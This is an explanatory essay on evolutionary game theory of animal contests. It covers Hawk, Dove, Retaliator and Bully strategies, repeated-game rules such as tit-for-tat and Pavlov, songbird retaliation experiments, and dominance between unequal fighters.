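If the prize is worth less than the wasted time, the population settles at a mixture of Retaliators and Bullies. For a prize of 4, wasted time of 6 and an injury of 10, the mixture is two thirds Retaliators and one third Bullies. Two Retaliators lose 1 each by displaying, so a Bully that gives way to a Retaliator and gets 0 does better. Drift is not a problem in this mixture, because Doves give way to Bullies and so do worse than Retaliators.

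None of these cases includes a stable mixture of Hawks and Bullies, which seems to contradict Gale and Eaves. The mixture is unstable because of a second tie in the payoffs that Schuster and colleagues used, where a Retaliator earns exactly as much as a Hawk whether the opponent is a Hawk or a Bully. Retaliators can therefore drift into the mixture, and once they begin to meet each other they do better than the Hawks, because they don't fight among themselves.

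In the 1973 simulation, a Hawk earns 74.6 against a Bully, while a Retaliator earns only 57.1. A Retaliator never strikes first, so it always takes the Bully's opening blow. When the Bully backs down, the Retaliator returns to harmless moves, which lets the Bully attack again. A Hawk moves first in half its contests and keeps attacking when the Bully backs down. This difference keeps Retaliators out of the mixture of Hawks and Bullies. The simplified payoffs omit the difference, so they don't produce that mixture as an alternative outcome.

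Neither tie is likely to be exact in real animals. Whether Doves do slightly better or worse than Retaliators determines whether a peaceful population remains able to defend itself. The same comparison between Hawks and Retaliators determines whether a violent population can become peaceful.

### What breaks the tie between Doves and Retaliators

Retaliators might gain a little by testing their opponents. Maynard Smith and Price thought that in most species, animals that are good at harmless fighting are probably good at dangerous fighting too. An animal could then use a harmless contest to learn which opponents it could safely attack, instead of probing at random.

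Suppose that this ability gives a Retaliator V/2 + g against a Dove, where g is small, and leaves the Dove with V/2 − g. Retaliator then satisfies the first condition for an ESS, and selection removes Doves as they appear. If V = 2, C = 4 and g = 0.1, Retaliators do better than Doves as long as Hawks make up less than 9% of the population. But in a population of half Hawks and half Doves, a rare Retaliator still averages only 0.05, against 0.5 for the others, so Retaliators cannot spread and the population stays violent.

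Weapons, muscles and vigilance use energy even when nobody attacks. If staying ready to fight lowers a Retaliator's fitness in every contest, even slightly, and Doves avoid this loss, Doves spread by selection rather than by chance. When V is below C, Hawks add to the Retaliators' disadvantage, so Retaliators die out and leave only Hawks and Doves. When V exceeds C, Retaliators regain their advantage over Doves once Hawks are common enough for the benefit of fighting back to outweigh the loss from staying ready.

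Doves have the advantage here because they rely on Retaliators to deter Hawks and don't have to maintain the ability to fight. Similarly, an army that has not fought for forty years looks like a waste of money, whether or not it prevented a war.

Clumsiness also favours Doves, at least in the example in *Evolutionary games under incompetence*. At any competence between one third and one, Doves do slightly better than Retaliators and replace them. Hawks then invade, and the population settles at a mixture of Hawks and Doves.

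In the example, an animal that means to display sometimes attacks by mistake. A Dove that meets such an opponent retreats and gets 0, but a Retaliator fights and averages −1. A slightly clumsy Dove is more likely to attack by mistake than a slightly clumsy Retaliator. This lowers the Dove's payoff, but by less than it gains from avoiding fights that other animals start by mistake. With different assumptions about which mistakes each type makes, Retaliators could do better than Doves.

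### False alarms

A Retaliator can also mistake a harmless display for an attack. Suppose it does this with the same small probability e in each contest with a peaceful opponent, whether Dove or Retaliator, and attacks in response. Suppose also that once two Retaliators start fighting, they continue like two Hawks until one is injured.

If the opponent is a Dove, it retreats, and the mistake gains the Retaliator V/2 at the Dove's expense. If the opponent is another Retaliator, it fights back, and each of them loses C/2 on average. Either of the two can make the mistake, so the chance of such a fight is about 2e. The payoffs are then:

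| | Against Dove | Against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | V/2 | V/2 − eV/2 |
| Retaliator | V/2 + eV/2 | V/2 − eC |

If r is again the share of Retaliators, a Retaliator's average payoff minus a Dove's is

e(V/2 − rC).

Retaliators spread when their share of the population, r, is below V/(2C) and decline when it is above, so the mix of the two types settles at r = V/(2C). The frequency of false alarms affects only how quickly the population gets there. With V = 2 and C = 4, one quarter of the population ends up as Retaliators, but keeping Hawks out requires V/(V + C), which is one third. V/(2C) is smaller than V/(V + C) whenever V is below C, so in any species where injury costs more than the prize is worth, false alarms of this kind eventually let Hawks invade.

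However, if the prize's value V is more than twice C, Doves cannot invade, because Retaliators gain more from attacking Doves by mistake than they lose from accidental fights with each other.

The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that an accidental fight continues to the end. Let L be the average loss to each Retaliator from an accidental fight, so that L is C/2 in a full fight. The proportion of Retaliators then settles at V/(4L), or at 100% if V/(4L) is more than 1. This is enough to keep Hawks out if L is less than (V + C)/4. With V = 2 and C = 4, each Retaliator loses an average of 2 in a full fight and the limit is 1.5, so making accidental fights just over a quarter less harmful would keep Hawks out.

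The Prober-Retaliators in the 1973 simulation had a rule that would stop a fight started by mistake: an animal that has attacked first goes back to harmless moves if its opponent fights back. If a Retaliator followed this rule after a false alarm, the fight would consist of at most one blow from each side. With the simulation's values for injuries and scratches, each animal would lose about 11 points on average, compared with 50 or more in a full fight. That loss is less than V/4, which is 15 if the reward for saving time is ignored, so Retaliators would lose too little from their false alarms for Doves to gain on them. Hawks would gain nothing from the rule, because a Retaliator following it would still fight back against a real attack.

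### Stealing food

Models of food theft include a similar tie, but measure the cost of fighting in time. Broom, Luther and colleagues (2008), in *A game-theoretic model of kleptoparasitic behavior in polymorphic populations*, modelled animals that search for food, spend some time handling each item before they can eat it, and may lose it to a thief in the meantime. Gulls and oystercatchers both do this. An animal either attacks others for their food or does not, and either resists thieves or does not, which gives four strategies:

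| | Resists thieves | Gives up its food |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Hawk | Marauder |
| Does not attack | Retaliator | Dove |

A Marauder resembles a Bully, but it will fight an owner that resists. It doesn't defend its own food. No animal gets injured in this model, and fighting only takes up time that the animals could have spent searching or eating.

Doves and Retaliators do equally well if there are no thieves, so each can drift into a population of the other. Broom and colleagues assume that a few thieves are always present. Retaliators then do better than Doves if an owner's chance of winning a fight is greater than the number of food items it could expect to find in the time a fight takes. Otherwise, an owner does better to surrender the food and look for more. The same logic applies to the Hawk-Dove-Retaliator game, with V and C in place of food and time. The presence of a few attackers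 favours Retaliators if fighting back gains more than it loses on average, and Doves otherwise.

Even when resisting is advantageous, a population of Retaliators may not be the only possible outcome. In one set of values that Broom and colleagues used, thieves win a quarter of their fights, a fight lasts half a minute on average and an item takes a minute to handle. If thieves and honest foragers also both find one item per minute of searching, a population of Retaliators resists thieves at any density. But a population of Marauders is also stable if it is dense enough to have more than one forager in the area that a thief can search in a minute.

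At one and a half times that density, the formulas in the paper give two minutes per item in both populations. A lone Marauder among Retaliators needs about 2.2 minutes because it wastes time on fights it usually loses. A lone Retaliator among Marauders needs about 2.6 minutes because thieves keep challenging it, and it fights all of them but never steals anything back.

Neither population has any fights. The Marauders steal constantly and always give way, so each animal loses about as much food as it takes. On average they have no net loss, unlike animals in the mixture of Hawks and Bullies. The absence of fighting in a species is therefore weak evidence that its members would fight back. To find out, an observer would have to watch what happens when one animal tries to take another's food.

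For some values in this model, Hawk, Marauder and Retaliator are all stable alternatives. Broom and colleagues point out that identical populations in different places could therefore behave completely differently because of history or chance.

### When the cost of fighting evolves

All these calculations hold C fixed, although the weapons, strength and recklessness that determine it also evolve. Király and colleagues let fighting ability evolve along with the probability of playing Hawk. Ability affects an animal's chance of winning an escalated fight and how badly it gets hurt if it loses. They assumed that behaviour evolves much faster than ability.

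In one worked example, ability runs from 0 to 1 and represents something like courage. An animal with more of it wins more often, but past a certain point it also suffers worse injuries when it loses. If the prize is worth 1 and an injury in a fight between equals subtracts 4, ability stops evolving at 5/8, and animals play Hawk a quarter of the time. An animal with slightly more courage would lose more from injuries than it gained from extra wins.

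In this example, the injury cost between opponents of equal ability is always 4, whatever that ability is. Király and colleagues give two other examples in which the cost changes with ability. Evolution ends where the cost is locally highest in one and where it is locally lowest in the other.

Their model contains only Hawks and Doves, but the thresholds derived above show that more dangerous weapons, by raising the injury cost C, would reduce both the share of Retaliators that a population needs and the share it can keep. With a prize of 1 and an injury cost of 4, a fifth of the population must be Retaliators to keep Hawks out. If the injury cost rises to 8, one ninth is enough. But a Retaliator's payoff from meeting a Hawk is then 3.5 lower than a Dove's, compared with 1.5 lower before, so rare Hawks shift the population towards Doves more quickly. If false alarms led to full fights, only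 one sixteenth of the population would remain Retaliators, down from one eighth at the lower injury cost, and both shares are too small to keep Hawks out.

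## Why fight back when giving way is cheaper: commitment and repeated encounters

Once a Hawk has attacked, it is too late for a Retaliator to deter it. The Retaliator can fight back, for an average payoff of (V − C)/2, or give way and get 0. With V = 2 and C = 4, carrying out its threat to fight loses it 1 on average. Retaliators keep Hawks out of their population only because they do fight back, but each would do better to give way and leave the fighting to the others.

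The problem arises only when C exceeds V, and even then it disappears if enough attackers are bluffing. Suppose that a fraction b of attackers retreat when the victim fights back, and that the rest fight like Hawks. Fighting back then earns bV + (1 − b)(V − C)/2, which is more than 0 if

b > (C − V)/(C + V).

In the example, more than one attacker in three has to be a bluffer for fighting back to be the better choice. With the payoffs from the 1973 simulation, more than about 53% of attackers have to be Bullies, because a Retaliator averages 57.1 against a Bully and −22.3 against a Hawk, while a Dove gets 19.5 against either by leaving at once.

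### Rare attacks and rare mistakes

Selection acts on the average effect of fighting back over all the contests in an animal's life, and most of those contests may involve no attack. If one opponent in a thousand is a Hawk, the habit lowers a Retaliator's average payoff by 0.001 compared with a Dove's. In a population of a hundred animals, luck in breeding matters far more than a difference of that size. When retaliation successfully deters attacks, Retaliators lose almost nothing by it, so they can persist for a long time even though fighting back never benefits the animal that does it.

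Attacks can also happen by accident. In 1983 the economist Reinhard Selten extended the theory of evolutionarily stable strategies to games in which players move one after another. In such games, some situations never arise as long as everybody follows the common strategy, and two strategies that differ only in those situations earn the same payoff. Doves and Retaliators tie for this reason. Selten supposed that players occasionally make a wrong move, so that these situations do arise, and asked which strategies remain stable as mistakes become rarer.

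When C exceeds V, accidental attacks that turn into full fights shift the population from Retaliators towards Doves, just as rare Hawks do. Making mistakes a hundred times rarer makes the shift a hundred times slower, but it still continues until Hawks can invade.

Mistaken attacks can instead favour Retaliators if the attacker stops as soon as its opponent fights back, as a Prober-Retaliator does. A Retaliator attacked this way earns V/2 minus its average loss in the brief fight, while a Dove would run away and earn 0. The Retaliator therefore does better as long as that loss is less than V/2.

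### Anger as a commitment

A person can gain from a threat that would be foolish to carry out, if others believe it. Cant (2010), in *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, gives the example of a kidnapper who threatens to kill a hostage. If the family refuses to pay, killing the hostage gains the kidnapper little or nothing, so the threat works only if the kidnapper has somehow committed to carrying it out. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished such threats from "warnings", which announce something the threatener would want to do anyway. Cant expects animals to use mostly warnings, because they may be unable to commit to an act that brings no immediate gain.

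One of the clearest examples of an effective threat in animals is a warning in this sense. In a goby that lives in coral, the largest fish in a group breed and the others queue in order of size. Wong and colleagues, whose experiments Cant describes, paired fish of different sizes in the laboratory. The larger fish tolerated a much smaller one, but drove it out if they were closer in size than neighbouring ranks ever are in the wild. The largest subordinates often ended up evicting the dominant fish, so it had good reason to drive them out. In intact groups, subordinates stopped feeding as they approached the size at which eviction became likely. A dominant goby therefore loses almost nothing by maintaining the threat, like a Retaliator, but it also gains by carrying the threat out. Across species, Cant found little evidence of effective threats, though few researchers had designed experiments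 that could detect them.

Anger might provide the commitment that a Retaliator lacks. The economists Jack Hirshleifer (1987) and Robert Frank (*Passions within Reason*, 1988) argued that emotions can make threats believable. People who lose their temper when attacked fight back without weighing what they will lose, so anyone who knows this has a reason to leave them alone. But an attacker can work out that people known to calculate coolly will give way.

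This works only if potential attackers notice the temper before they attack. Suppose an attacker recognises a hot-tempered Retaliator with probability q and, if it does, settles for a peaceful contest. The Retaliator earns qV/2 + (1 − q)(V − C)/2 against such an attacker, while a Dove earns 0. The Retaliator does better if q exceeds 1 − V/C, which is one half in the example. At q = 0.75 it earns 0.5.

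But an animal that looked just as fierce and ran away when attacked would earn 0.75, because it would get the same protection without ever having to fight. Such bluffers would spread, attackers would learn to ignore the signs of anger, and q would fall. Once q fell below one half, animals with a real temper would do worse than Doves. Commitment through anger therefore needs a sign that is hard to fake. Cant makes the same point about threats in general. An animal has an incentive to exaggerate its willingness to act, so others should believe only signals that require some sacrifice from the signaller.

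In 1973, Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that the best reply to a Hawk is to retreat at once. If animals can recognise reckless opponents, an animal therefore benefits from faking "wild, incontrollable rage", and others then benefit from calling its bluff. The two suggested that an animal might do better to be truly maniacal in a way that others could not fake, and gave male elephants in musth as a possible example. During musth, a dark fluid runs down the male's face from glands near his temples. Other elephants avoid him, and any rise in his rank may outlast the musth.

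The elephant example also shows a weakness in anger as an explanation of restraint. Others give way to an elephant in musth whether or not they have provoked it, so a visible commitment to fight can help an aggressor take things as well as help a victim keep them. Anger protects peaceful animals only if attacks trigger it. It also fails against an opponent that doesn't notice it. Cant suggests that in some paper wasps, dominant females, which rarely leave the nest, may be insensitive to their subordinates' threats to leave because they don't know what the subordinates could gain elsewhere.

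### Meeting the same opponent again

If the same two animals meet repeatedly, fighting back may benefit a victim by changing how the attacker behaves next time. The usual model is a series of rounds of the Hawk-Dove game, in which both animals choose simultaneously whether to attack or display. The victim of a surprise attack therefore loses that round's prize and can respond only in the next round. After each round, another follows with probability δ, so the animals meet 1/(1 − δ) times on average.

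Suppose that both animals display until one attacks, and that the victim then attacks in every later round. Game theorists call this rule Grim. Two peaceful animals each earn V/2 per round, which adds up to V/(2(1 − δ)) on average. An animal that attacks takes V in the first round. If it then gives way in every later round, it gets nothing more, so attacking fails if

V/(2(1 − δ)) > V, which means δ > 1/2.

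In other words, the two animals have to expect more than two meetings on average, whatever the prize is worth.

If the attacker keeps fighting instead, it earns (V − C)/2 in each later round. Attacking then fails if

V/2 > (1 − δ)V + δ(V − C)/2, which means δ > V/(V + C).

This is also the share of Retaliators that a population needs to keep Hawks out. The uncontested prize in the first round corresponds to meeting a Dove, and each later fight corresponds to meeting a Retaliator.

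An attacker can choose whichever continuation suits it, so δ must exceed both thresholds. When C is greater than V, fighting on is worse for the attacker than giving way, and δ must exceed one half. When V is greater than C, fighting on is better, and δ must exceed a higher value. With V = 10 and C = 4, that value is about 0.71, which corresponds to an average of three and a half meetings.

The calculation assumes that the victim stays hostile. If the attacker gives way, the victim benefits from staying hostile because it takes the whole prize each time. But if the attacker keeps fighting and C exceeds V, both animals lose and the victim would do better to yield, so the original problem recurs in every round. Permanent surrender is also stable in this case, because if one animal always attacks and the other always gives way, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

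*Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* refers to the folk theorem, a general result that a very large class of strategies is in equilibrium when δ is close to 1. Repeated meetings therefore make restraint possible, but they also allow many other arrangements, including one animal dominating the other, which is especially likely when one of them is stronger.

The same paper notes that an earlier model, *Evolutionarily stable strategies in the repeated hawk-dove game* (Houston and McNamara, 1991), also allowed only Hawk and Dove as moves, and groups it with models in which winners and losers end up with unequal shares of resources. Repetition can also mean a series of contests with the population at large. *The Hawk–Dove game as an average-cost problem* (McNamara and colleagues, 1991) models animals that compete for one food item after another and can adjust their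 behaviour to their energy reserves. The risk to each animal depends on the average aggressiveness of the rest of the population, which it can hardly change by fighting back, so it gains nothing by trying to deter a particular opponent.

### Teaching an attacker to stop

Suppose that an attacker will continue for as long as its victim gives way, but that each fight has a chance a of persuading it to stop for good, after which the two animals share peacefully. Each fight costs the victim (C − V)/2 on average, and each peaceful round afterwards gains it V/2. If the victim can expect n more meetings, where n = δ/(1 − δ), fighting back is worthwhile when

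a × n > (C − V)/V.

With V = 2 and C = 4, the right-hand side is 1. An animal that expects nine more meetings should fight back if each fight has more than a one-in-nine chance of ending the attacks. If C is 8, the chance has to be more than one in three. (The formula is too favourable to fighting if a serious injury also ends the relationship or makes the victim easier to rob.)

The gain now goes to the animal that fought, whereas in the 1973 model a Retaliator's fights mostly protected other members of the population. But this gain depends on the attacker being able to learn. Against a Hawk that inherits its behaviour and never changes it, a is zero and fighting back gains nothing, however often the two meet. A stubborn attacker may also teach its victim to give way, and the formula does not determine which of two equally strong animals learns first.

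Animals that live in groups often attack companions that have harmed their interests, and subordinates that are attacked may stop the harmful behaviour. Cant describes a field study of a cichlid fish whose helpers assist a breeding pair. Researchers removed helpers for four to six hours. When the helpers returned, the other fish attacked them or drove them out, and those that could stay worked harder afterwards. This fits the idea that helpers learn from punishment, but in a laboratory experiment, helpers also worked harder after researchers had prevented them from defending the group, even though they had not been evicted. They may have been trying to avoid punishment.

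Cleaner fish provide clearer evidence of learning. They eat parasites off larger fish, known as clients, but prefer to bite the clients themselves. In the laboratory, researchers replaced the clients with plastic plates carrying two kinds of food, and withdrew some plates whenever a cleaner ate its preferred food. The cleaners quickly learned to avoid that food more on those plates than on plates that stayed. Withdrawing a plate imitates a client that leaves rather than one that fights back, but the experiment still shows an animal changing its behaviour because of how a partner responds.

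Animals learn much less from punishment when they can easily recover from it or when it also hits those that did nothing to provoke it. Dominant banded mongooses evict females to limit breeding, but the evicted females often return, and the dominants sometimes evict females that haven't bred. Cant reports no evidence that subordinates hold back from breeding to avoid eviction.

### Tit-for-tat and the cost of mistakes

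Once its opponent attacks, Grim attacks in every later round. Tit-for-tat displays in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, so it answers one attack with one attack. Tit-for-tat is best known from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected than if both did. The Hawk-Dove game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when V exceeds C.

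Dilão and Graciano, in *Evaluating deterministic policies in two-player iterated games*, prove that if one player uses tit-for-tat, both players get the same average payoff per round in the long run. In the Hawk-Dove game, one animal does better than the other only in rounds where it attacks and the other displays. If a tit-for-tat animal is attacked while displaying, it then attacks until its opponent displays, which cancels the opponent's advantage before the opponent can gain another.

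However, an equal average is not quite enough to deter attacks. An animal that attacks a tit-for-tat player gets V, and if it then accepts the return attack, it gets 0 in the next round and peace after that. Without the attack, it would have earned V/2 in each of the two rounds. The totals are the same, but the attacker gets its share first and the second round might never happen, so attacking gains it (1 − δ)V/2, which is positive for any δ below 1. For a true dilemma, Dilão and Graciano require that two cooperating players earn more in total than an exploiter and its victim. In the Hawk-Dove game both pairs earn V, so taking turns to attack and give way yields the same total as sharing.

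A slightly longer punishment solves this. Suppose the victim attacks for two rounds, the original attacker gives way in both, and the victim then returns to peace. The initial attack is unprofitable when δ + δ² exceeds 1, or δ is above about 0.62. When C exceeds V, neither animal has a reason to deviate. The victim gains by attacking because it takes the prize unopposed, and the offender gains by yielding because fighting would lose it more and prolong the punishment. The threat is now a warning in Schelling's sense, but both animals have to agree about who attacked first.

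Mistakes matter much more in a long relationship than in a single contest, because one wrong move can start a feud. The table compares five rules for V = 2 and C = 4 when each animal makes the wrong move in 1% of rounds and the relationship lasts very long. The last column shows how likely another meeting must be for the rule to deter an attack when nobody makes mistakes.

| Rule followed by both animals | Average payoff per round with 1% mistakes | Deters attack if δ exceeds |
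|---|---|---|
| Grim | −0.95 | 0.50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.50 | never quite |
| Tit-for-tat that ignores one attack in three | 0.998 | never |
| Pavlov | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Two rounds of hostility, offender gives way | 0.999 | 0.62 |

Each animal would average 1 if both stayed peaceful and made no mistakes. Under Grim, the first mistake comes after about fifty rounds, and the fighting that follows almost never ends. Animals playing tit-for-tat move between peace, alternating attacks and full fights, with full fights in a quarter of rounds. They average 0.50, the same as in the mixture of half Hawks and half Doves.

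Ignoring some attacks ends feuds quickly but makes exploitation profitable. Against the version in the table, an animal that attacks in every second round averages 1.17 and leaves its victim with 0.83. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperation earns more in total than exploitation, tit-for-tat can forgive some defections without making exploitation profitable, but in the Hawk-Dove game it has no room to do this.

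Pavlov displays if both animals made the same move in the previous round, and attacks if their moves differed. Between two Pavlov players, a mistaken attack therefore leads to one fight, after which both display again. Pavlov also keeps attacking an opponent that never fights back, so unlike Grim or tit-for-tat it can remove the Doves that otherwise accumulate by drift. However, one fight is not enough to deter attackers if V exceeds C, because an animal can then attack Pavlov, fight once and still gain overall.

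The computer tournaments in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* were more favourable to Grim. Each contest lasted 1,000 rounds, and the opponents usually differed in strength. When animals could discover their relative strength only by fighting, mutants that fought to find out did badly against Grim, because it attacked them in every later round. Grim could become less common only by drift, through the chance spread of strategies that did equally well, such as Always Dove and tit-for-tat. But the Grim players in these tournaments never made a mistake, while the Pavlov players departed from their rule 1% of the time. In tournaments where some players knew their relative strength from the start, Pavlov was also part of a stable mixture when losing a fight was very harmful.

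### Songbirds and their neighbours

Territorial songbirds are good subjects for testing these ideas, because they have the same few neighbours for a whole season and can recognise each one by its song. Males fight hard over boundaries at first and then largely leave each other alone, while still reacting strongly to strangers. Biologists call this the "dear enemy" effect. If it depends on retaliation, an owner should become more aggressive toward a neighbour that has intruded, but not toward its other neighbours.

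Godard (1993), in *Tit for tat among neighboring hooded warblers*, tested this in a North Carolina forest with recorded songs. Godard first played a neighbour's song about 10 metres inside the boundary it shared with the subject and recorded the subject's reaction. Godard then simulated an intrusion by either the same neighbour or a stranger, with two playbacks at least 50 metres inside the territory. At least 45 minutes after the second, Godard repeated the boundary playback. Twelve males each received both treatments, eight to ten days apart and with different neighbours, and ten provided usable results.

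After a simulated intrusion by the neighbour, males approached the loudspeaker at the boundary sooner, came closer to it and stayed near it longer. They became more aggressive on all seven measures of behaviour, but after an intrusion by a stranger they did so on only three, and by much less. A difference this large between the treatments would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The males had reacted about equally strongly to both kinds of intruder inside the territory, so general excitement cannot easily explain why they later singled out the neighbour.

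In *Good neighbour, bad neighbour*, Akçay, Wood and colleagues (2009) simulated an intrusion by one of a song sparrow's neighbours. They then played that neighbour's song and a neutral neighbour's song, each from the boundary the sparrow shared with that neighbour. The sparrows responded more strongly to the intruder. In *Indirect reciprocity*, Akçay, Reed and colleagues (2010) put this difference at 1.28 standard deviations, which is large, and report that sparrows also respond to intrusions they only overhear.

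Both experiments show that birds retaliate selectively against particular neighbours, but it is less clear whether retaliation is what maintains the peace. *Good neighbour, bad neighbour* notes that earlier tests had found such retaliation in migratory species but not in species with long-term neighbours. This is awkward for the theory, because longer relationships should make retaliation more worthwhile.

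There are other explanations for the stronger response. An intrusion may raise the risk that the neighbour will mate with the owner's partner, and *Good neighbour, bad neighbour* suggests that the owner may be guarding against this. *Enemies are not always dear*, another playback study of song sparrows, links males' tolerance of their neighbours to whether the females are fertile. Godard considers the possibility that the owner has revised its estimate of how much the neighbour wants the land, and is prepared to contest it for longer. The measure itself is also open to doubt because, according to de Kort, Eldermire and colleagues (2009) in *The deterrent effect of bird song in territory defense*, biologists do not agree on whether birds should respond most strongly to the most or the least threatening intruder.

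The experiments also do not show a bird carrying out a threat at a loss to itself. Akçay and colleagues argue that an owner benefits immediately from being more aggressive towards an aggressive neighbour, because it may lose territory if it does nothing. Godard did not measure the gains and losses or test whether the warblers forgive, although there was no obvious increase in conflict between neighbours on the following days.

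The experiments also could not show how retaliation affects an intruder, because the intruder was a loudspeaker. To test whether fighting back teaches a neighbour to stay away, researchers would have to follow real intruders after the owner has attacked them and compare them with intruders that met no resistance.

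## When one side is stronger

The calculations so far mostly treat the two opponents as equally good fighters, which real animals seldom are. Biologists call an animal's fighting ability its "resource holding potential", or RHP. It depends on size, weapons and health, and sometimes on temporary advantages such as a better position. The models use x, the stronger animal's chance of winning an escalated fight, which is 0.5 when the opponents are equal.

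### How strong an attacker has to be

The comparison used earlier for striking first also works for strength. If peaceful contests are an even gamble, a stronger animal does better to attack a Retaliator when

xV − (1 − x)C > V/2, which means x > (V + 2C)/(2(V + C)).

With V = 2 and C = 4, attacking is better than displaying only if the chance of winning is above 0.83, so an animal that would win four fights out of five still does better to display. If C rises to 20, the threshold is about 0.95. An animal that displays already gets half the prize on average, so a fight can gain it only the other half, and even a small chance of a severe injury outweighs that. If the prize is worth more than avoiding an injury, a much smaller advantage is enough. With V = 10 and C = 4, the threshold is 0.64.

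The threshold is even higher if strength also helps in peaceful contests, as it does when deer push with locked antlers. If the stronger animal wins the same fraction x of pushing matches as of fights, attacking is never worthwhile, because it adds a risk of injury without adding any wins.

All of this assumes that the weaker animal fights back. It averages (1 − x)V − xC by fighting back and gets 0 by giving way. The table shows the problem for V = 2 and C = 4. Its last column gives the share of weaker animals that must fight back to make attacking them unprofitable, V/(2(1 − x)(V + C)).

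| x | Stronger animal's payoff from a fight | Weaker animal's payoff from a fight | Share that must fight back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 33% |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | −2.2 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −2.8 | 83% |

As the gap in strength widens, more of the weaker animals have to fight back, and each loses more by doing so. Suppose a mutant fights back against equal or weaker opponents and gives way to stronger ones. While nobody attacks, it does exactly as well as a Retaliator, so it can spread by drift, as Doves can. Once stronger animals start attacking weaker ones, it does better than a Retaliator.

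### When the weaker animal gives way

Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a Hawk-Dove game in which both animals know which of them is larger, and the larger wins a fight with probability x. They proved that a strategy cannot be stable if it mixes Hawk and Dove at random within a role. If C/V is greater than (1 − x)/x, a stable population follows the rule "escalate if larger, retreat if smaller". Otherwise fighting is worthwhile for both animals, so both escalate.

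The smaller animal retreats if its average payoff from fighting would be negative. This is always the case when C exceeds V, however slight the difference in strength. With V = 10 and C = 4, the smaller animal fights when x is below 0.71. Where smaller animals do retreat, the population looks as peaceful as one made up of Retaliators because nobody gets hurt, but the larger animal takes every prize.

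Maynard Smith and Parker also found a stable rule, which they called paradoxical, in which the smaller animal escalates and the larger one retreats. It is stable if C/V is greater than x/(1 − x), where x is the larger animal's chance of winning an escalated fight. With V = 2 and C = 4, x must be less than two-thirds. A larger animal that escalated instead of retreating would then have a negative average payoff, even if it were more likely to win the fight.

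They doubted that this happens in nature, because the common-sense rule is always available too and is easier to reach. Suppose that V = 2, C = 4 and x = 0.6, and that a population ignores size and escalates half the time. The larger animal gains 0.3 by escalating instead of displaying, while the smaller one loses 0.3, so selection pushes the population towards the common-sense rule.

### Repeated contests between unequal animals

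Repeated meetings could in principle help the weaker animal, since fighting back now might prevent attacks later. Hall, Porter and Dawkins, in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, tested this in computer tournaments where each pair of animals played a long series of Hawk-Dove games for a resource worth 1 per round. Injury in a fight reduced the winner's payoff by 0.1 and the loser's by 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2, depending on the tournament. For each pair, the program drew one animal's chance of winning uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

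Sixteen strategies competed, seven of which used exact knowledge of that chance. Only one was an ESS by itself in all three tournaments. An animal with this strategy gives way if it is the weaker one and would lose on average by fighting. It attacks in every round if its opponent would give way, or if it expects more from fighting than from sharing. Otherwise it plays tit-for-tat. When both animals follow this strategy, the outcome depends on the stronger one's chance of winning:

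| Injury to the loser | They share | They fight in every round after the first | The stronger dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | below 0.64 | 0.64 to 0.82 | above 0.82 |
| 0.6 | below 0.60 | never | above 0.60 |
| 1.2 | never | never | always |

Since every chance of winning was equally likely, about 27% of pairs share when injuries are mildest, 20% at the middle level and none when injuries are worst. Hall, Porter and Dawkins conclude that sharing is stable only when fights do little harm and the animals are similar in strength, and that dominance is stable in most other situations. They suggest this is why dominance hierarchies are so widespread among animals.

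This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a more serious injury deters a stronger attacker. For the animals to share, the stronger one must prefer sharing to a fight, and the weaker one must prefer a fight to giving way. A more serious injury makes the first condition more likely to hold and the second less likely. The next table shows the limit for each condition when V = 2, assuming that the winner of a fight is unharmed.

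| C | Stronger animal prefers sharing if x is below | Weaker animal prefers fighting back if x is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

By definition x is at least 0.5, so when C is 2 or more the weaker animal never prefers to fight back. Sharing can persist under the greatest inequality when the harm from an injury is half the value of the prize, and even then the stronger animal must win fewer than two fights in three. The single-contest calculation gave a more optimistic result because it assumed that a Retaliator always fights back, however much harm it risks.

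A version of that more hopeful answer also appears in the tournament results, where one of the other strategies plays tit-for-tat unless the difference in strength is extreme. With an injury of 1.2, animals that follow it share unless one of them would win more than about 81% of fights. They average 99.3 over the whole series, and none of the other fifteen strategies does better against them. A mutant that attacks whenever it is stronger averages only 79.4.

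However, a mutant that gives way whenever it would lose by fighting also averages 99.3, because nobody attacks it, so it can spread by drift. Once such mutants exceed about 38% of the population, attacking whenever one is stronger becomes the better strategy. The risk of severe injury does deter strong attackers in this population, but selection doesn't maintain the weaker animals' willingness to fight. When fights do little harm, selection does maintain it, because the weaker animal gains more by fighting back than by giving way.

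But when the loser's injury was only 0.2, more than a third of pairs fought constantly, because the stronger animal gained by attacking and the weaker one gained by resisting. Animals using the stable strategy averaged only 87.5 in that tournament, compared with 99.3 in the other two, where they never fought each other. Dominance avoids injuries as effectively as sharing does, but one side gets everything.

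### Finding out who is stronger

Animals rarely know their exact chance of winning. In further tournaments, Hall, Porter and Dawkins had contestants learn their chances from the results of their fights. The most successful learners attacked at first and became less aggressive if they lost, and several started out too optimistic.

One successful type, for example, behaved as though it had already won four fights. When losing was most harmful, this animal would give way only after losing its first five fights. A learner without the bias would give way after losing its first, and because it would then have no more fights, it would never discover that it had been unlucky. An animal that wins 70% of its fights has a 30% chance of losing the first one, but only about one chance in 400 of losing the first five.

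Grewal, Hall and colleagues (2018) argue in *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* that the stakes of an early fight are all the resources an animal would lose by wrongly accepting a subordinate position. Those stakes can justify a real fight over something trivial. They would also explain why animals in newly formed groups often fight hard and then settle into a mostly peaceful hierarchy.

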